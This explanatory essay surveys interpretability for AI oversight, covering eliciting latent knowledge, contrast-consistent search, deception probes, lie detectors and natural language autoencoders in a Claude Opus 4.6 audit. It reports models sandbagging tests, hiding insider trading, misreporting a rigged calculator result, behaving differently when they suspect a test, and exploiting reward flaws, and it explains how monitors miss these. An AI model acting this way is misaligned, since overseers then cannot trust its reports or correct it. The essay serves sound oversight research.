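All these readings use human words, so they can only describe a distinction badly if it has no human equivalent. In September 2026, Pierucci and colleagues argued that language models may contain such distinctions, which they call xeno-representations, from the Greek for "foreign". A new idea built from familiar parts, such as a mermaid, doesn't count, because anyone who knows about people and fish can understand it.

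Part of their case is mathematical. Every set of a model's internal states defines a property, namely that of belonging to the set. A description is a finite string of symbols, so all descriptions can be arranged in a numbered list. If there are infinitely many states, a construction by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows that at least one property has no description.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … |
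|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes | … |
| Description 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No | … |
| Description 3 | No | No | **No** | … |
| New property | No | No | Yes | … |

The new property reverses each bolded answer. It differs from description 1 on state 1, from description 2 on state 2, and so on. No description on the list matches it, so there are more possible properties than possible descriptions.

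Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a network running on one has only finitely many states. N states have 2^N possible properties, and in principle one could describe each property by listing the states that have it. But the lists soon become unmanageable. A single 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, which gives 2^65,536 properties.

The argument shows only that distinctions people cannot easily describe could exist. As Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge, nearly all the properties it counts are arbitrary collections of states that are of no use to any model. The same argument would apply to the possible temperatures of a cup of tea. Any distinction a real network computes also has a finite description, because the network's weights and code specify the calculation. Counting properties does not show whether people can find a description short enough to understand, which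 is the question that matters.

Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat the existence of xeno-representations as a question for experiments. A candidate would have to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can find the same internal structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing it affects the model's computation or behaviour in a specific way, compared with suitable control changes.
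3. The available methods of interpretation give weak or inconsistent descriptions of it, even though the structure itself is stable.

They also recommend choosing a candidate direction on one set of data and testing it on another. Otherwise, researchers who search thousands of directions are likely to find some with striking effects by chance.

The third condition is the hardest to interpret. A structure may be hard to describe because the model's concept is foreign to us or because the method has divided the network in the wrong place. For example, a direction that blends two ordinary concepts could turn up repeatedly and affect the output when steered, yet have no sensible name. To rule this out, researchers would need good evidence that the model uses the structure as a unit, which is already hard to get for familiar concepts. A candidate may also later prove to have an ordinary meaning,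 as Pierucci and colleagues accept.

Nobody has yet confirmed a case. Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples, such as a feature that responds to deceptive promises, unexpected turns in music, exceptions to legal rules and late branches in computer programs. People might call these broken expectations, while the model groups them by some more precise relation.

The closest experimental precedents they cite come from agents trained together on a shared task. Such agents can develop signals that work almost perfectly but are hard for people to interpret. This does not show that the agents have concepts people lack, because an unfamiliar code can still express familiar distinctions.

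The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none exist. Most methods start from human labels, and researchers often judge even unlabelled features by whether people can name them, so features without a clear meaning are likely to look like failures of the method. Before calling a feature foreign, researchers could also test whether people can learn to recognise and apply it. The grandmasters had no adequate label for AlphaZero's plans, but they seem to have learned something about them from examples.

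## 2021–2026: what the mismatch means for oversight

People who oversee an AI system want to know what it believes and whether it is deceiving them. Belief and deception are human categories, and a model may not have a single internal state that corresponds to either. Researchers described this problem in 2021 and have since tried to solve it with consistency tests, probes and written descriptions of activations.

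### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. A component called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out a plan whose footage looks good to them.

Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might let a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then take the real one. The footage would look fine, but the predictor can predict the footage correctly only by taking the tampering into account, so it has the information people need.

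Developers could try to extract this information by adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers the hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

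- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's own account of the situation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** uses only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| What happens | Footage | Direct translator | Human simulator |
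|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays (in training) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft (in training) | Empty stand | No | No |
| A theft with undetectable tampering (not in training) | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training case correctly, so they have the same loss. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

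Better labels can expose some reporters that imitate human judgment, but not all of them. If someone secretly tampered with the vault and then labeled the footage truthfully, a reporter that imitates a casual observer would get those cases wrong. A reporter that imitates the most careful reasoning people are capable of could still get them right. It would fail when the tampering relies on something people don't understand, but nobody can label those cases.

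Developers could also favour the simpler reporter, but whether this helps depends on how far the two ontologies differ. If the predictor's categories resemble ours, the translator only has to match them to ours, while the human simulator has to include a whole model of how people reason. If the predictor describes the world only in terms of atoms, the translator needs long rules for recognising a diamond. These rules get longer as the ontologies move further apart, while the human simulator stays the same size. Eventually the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and favouring simplicity selects the wrong reporter.

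The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, offered prizes for further ideas. One idea in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. The human simulator has to give the same answer for both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other hidden difference between the situations.

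Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of any case in which it would fail, however unlikely. Their argument therefore shows that these methods offer no guarantee, but it does not show that ordinary training tends to produce human simulators. They are also unsure how much of the remaining problem comes from the difference in ontologies, and suggest it could be 5% or 50%.

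### Searching for truth by consistency

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find what a model knows without using human labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values, a property they expected few features other than truth to share.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records an activation for each text and subtracts the average activation of all texts with the same ending, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

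loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The method's accuracy on the same model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after). The method seemed to give overseers what they need, a way to read the right answer from a model that gives the wrong one.

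A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proved that the loss cannot single out truth. Suppose a probe tracks any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. It outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the lowest possible loss. The loss measures only whether the probe gives opposite answers to the two texts, and a probe can do this for any such property.

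The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly instead.

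In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned whether someone called Alice thought the review was positive. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, the prompt described Alice's attitudes only in general terms, and nearly half of the probes still learned her opinion on the topics those attitudes affected. These probes resemble the human simulator because they predict what a particular person would say.

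Contrast-consistent search therefore seems to find whatever yes-or-no property is most prominent after the averages are subtracted. In the original experiments, this was often the correct answer. But *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge, and an overseer without labels cannot check whether it is.

### Probes for deception

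Other researchers trained probes to detect deception directly. One reason to do this, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, is that developers can't rely on safety tests if a model might deceive them during the tests.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then supplied the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to detect which instruction it had received. They left out the last few tokens so that the probe could not rely on whether the finished statement was true.

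Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random deceptive reply than to a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUC was above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies.

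A monitor with these rates could still produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, it would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 999 honest ones. The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat, and in later tests, such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of probe on ten datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, which is much smaller than the model in the earlier study. They also trained specialised probes by replacing the general instruction to be deceptive with instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The table gives the AUC for some of the datasets.

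| Behaviour in the dataset | General probe | Best specialised probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying when told to, in a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a false claim when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

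The figures for specialised probes are optimistic because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe they could choose in advance averaged 0.721. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained the information, but the direction that separated honest from deceptive replies differed between datasets.

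An AUC of 0.374 means the general probe tended to give honest replies higher scores than deceptive ones. In one example, a prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about an aircraft fault. The probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to whether the model departs from its role, which usually accompanies dishonesty but in this case accompanied honesty.

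The 16 types may not match the model's own categories either. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, false alarms and white lies gave very similar scores to the same replies, and all 16 probes fell into four groups. The researchers also generated a dataset for each type, and only 8 of the 16 probes ranked among the top three on their own type's dataset. For these probes, the distinction people make between exaggeration and forgery looks largely like one the researchers assumed.

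Training a whole model to detect lies leads to similar problems. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a reply was a lie. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking a model without the extra training.

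Detectors transferred best between situations that looked alike. For example, one trained on a false claim of inability also worked on deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that their categories, which came from human intuitions about deception, may not correspond to anything the models represent. They didn't examine activations, so this is one of several possible explanations. In some cases the model may have had no access to the reason for its own answer.

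Lie detection may get easier with larger models. Qwen3-235B reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers asked it whether a reply was a lie. But in some of the scenarios the prompt told the model to lie, and anyone who reads the whole conversation can see that instruction. EleutherAI, a research group that ran a lie-detection contest, warns that the lies in such tests often concern facts that a judge can check without understanding the model's goals. Success on these tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch a model that misleads people on matters they can't check.

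### Why labelled examples are hard to get

Researchers need examples of deception to test these detectors, but Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough reliable ones. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

Many misleading acts are not strategic. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door and then runs off to play may only have learned that whining gets it outside. One could test this by watching what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not tracking what the owner believes, whereas a poker player would change tactics if the opponent stopped believing the bluff.

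The same uncertainty arises with language models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to fool the monitor or had only acquired a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

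Role-play causes a second difficulty. In one test prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a false assurance, but surrounded it with descriptions of its posture and expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked who was most likely to have written prompts like this one, the model often guessed an AI safety researcher. A novelist who writes a lying character isn't deceiving the reader, and the model may have been doing something similar.

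That prompt comes from the MASK benchmark, which also supplied five of the datasets Natarajan and colleagues used, including the one on which the AUC was 0.374. That low score may partly reflect the labels, because if the model treats a scenario as fiction, a probe that doesn't flag its reply as deceptive isn't clearly wrong.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. It dropped the role much more easily when they had told it to pretend to be Qwen. They conclude that the plain statement may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were mistakes rather than lies.

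Biologists can usually assume that an animal has some basic goals, such as finding food, and work out its beliefs from its actions. Researchers don't know a language model's goals or its beliefs, and many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour. In a plain conversation, the model also takes no action that could contradict its words, so models that use tools give better evidence.

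Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could count a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. This gives clear labels, but it treats all unstated deception as honest, so researchers can't use it to test whether a detector would catch such deception. They could also look for any statement the model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what the model knows.

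A deception probe trained on simple lies may still work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues accept this, but they argue that nobody can currently test whether it does. A developer would want such a test before delaying a model's release because of a probe's reading.

### What a wrong category costs

Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitoring systems can look only for categories that people can specify. If these categories do not match the distinctions a model uses, overseers can go wrong in at least three ways.

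**A monitor can track something that only correlates with its target.** The general deception probe seems to respond partly to fiction and to departures from a role. Researchers had also used the refusal direction to detect harmful requests, but some jailbreaks weaken refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Such monitors work well only when the correlate and the target occur together, and attackers look for cases where they don't.

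**Fixing one behaviour can leave another with the same name unchanged.** People call both flattery and agreement with false claims sycophancy, but steering against agreement had little effect on flattery in most of the models tested. A developer who measured only agreement could announce that a model was no longer sycophantic even though it flattered users as much as before.

**A data screen can approve examples that a model will generalise from in harmful ways.** Training on bad advice about cars can lead a model to suggest robbing a bank, and a screen for violence or malice is unlikely to reject advice about cars. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

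An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how easily this can happen by accident. It sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Its training data included prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. The model seems to have learned from these examples to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The examples were harmless, so a screen for dangerous content would have let them through.

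### Descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the mistranslated examples using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. Researchers also used these autoencoders in the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that plausibly suggested the language. The first apparent clue was the word "vodka", but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

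They then examined five conversations, each of which had switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect faulty translations, which they later found in the training data. This finding strongly supports the descriptions because the search didn't depend on the descriptions being true.

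In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a map of its dictionary features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the misreported number. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A monitor that searched only for signs of deception would have missed this difference in timing.

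The audit also looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Opus 4.6 declined, and in one run it never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that is weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

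To measure how often the model suspected it was being tested, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that they flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of transcripts in a test of destructive actions, where the model never stated its suspicion. In ordinary use of Claude, they flagged less than 1%.

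The rate was 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) for Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both transcripts were conversations about designing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as a rough noise level and found rates above 5% on 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those 10, the model never said that it might be in a test.

Because nobody can observe what the model really believed, the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should:

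- It was higher in tests than in ordinary use.
- It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested and fell when they steered it away, on all six tests they tried.
- It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, though several of the changes were small enough to be chance.

These checks support using the measure to compare one test with another, but they don't show that a rate of 16% means the model suspected a test 16% of the time. The rate depends on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, sampling 50 tokens per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts in error (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it, probably because 50 tokens are a small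 sample of a long reply.

"Awareness of being tested" may also combine things that the model separates. A description counted if it called the situation a trap, but also if it recognised the format of SWE-bench or of a well-known science exam for AI models. One that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam did not count. A model might recognise a test's format without suspecting a trap, and a single rate can't show which of these states changes its behaviour.

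Descriptions can also help uncover a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scored its replies, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when they used natural language autoencoders, and in less than 3% when they used other interpretability tools.

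A sparse autoencoder found features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, while the descriptions sometimes mentioned the motive that connected them. This advantage is useful, but most attempts still failed, and descriptions from a later layer did not mention the motive. The test also favoured a method that uses words, because the researchers had taught the model about these flaws through written documents, so the motive already had a description in English.

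### When predicting behaviour is enough

One could reply that a monitor only needs to predict what a model will do, whatever categories the model uses. A smoke alarm, for example, is useful even though it detects particles in the air rather than fire.

Good evidence supports this reply in familiar cases. The deception probes were almost perfect when researchers trained and tested them on the same dataset. Smith and colleagues' definition of belief also partly supports the reply. In their view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict the system's behaviour, so the belief need not have its own internal representation. They add that developers can measure and reduce sycophancy from behaviour alone, without deciding whether it counts as deception.

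Sometimes a model may have no internal category that matches the researchers' category. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way without having any feature for that kind of attack, because each instance comes from a separate search through possible moves. An opponent can still learn to expect these attacks. If a model's deception were like this, a monitor that studied its behaviour might detect it better than a probe.

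The reply is much weaker for new cases. The results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a monitor that relies on a correlate of a behaviour can't be expected to keep working once the two stop occurring together. Knowing which distinction the model uses would help people predict where this will happen.

It also depends on people being able to check the outcome. In the vault, the human simulator predicts every answer that people would accept, so no test based on their judgments can expose it. The danger is greater because the system searches for plans that people will approve. If the reporter is wrong about a few plans that look excellent, the search will tend to find them. A monitor that is accurate on randomly chosen plans can therefore fail on the plan the system selects.

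A good correlate is often enough for a developer who wants to catch a known behaviour in familiar conditions and can check the results afterward. But overseers need some evidence about the reasons for a capable model's behaviour when it might mislead people about things they can't verify.

That evidence may not require a full translation into human categories. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond and asks whether overseers can tell if a model predicts that the diamond will stay or that someone will tamper with the cameras. Overseers would learn why the model normally predicts footage of the diamond, then raise an alarm if it predicts the same footage for a different reason. They would not need a name for the new reason, but they would have to investigate harmless changes as well as thefts.
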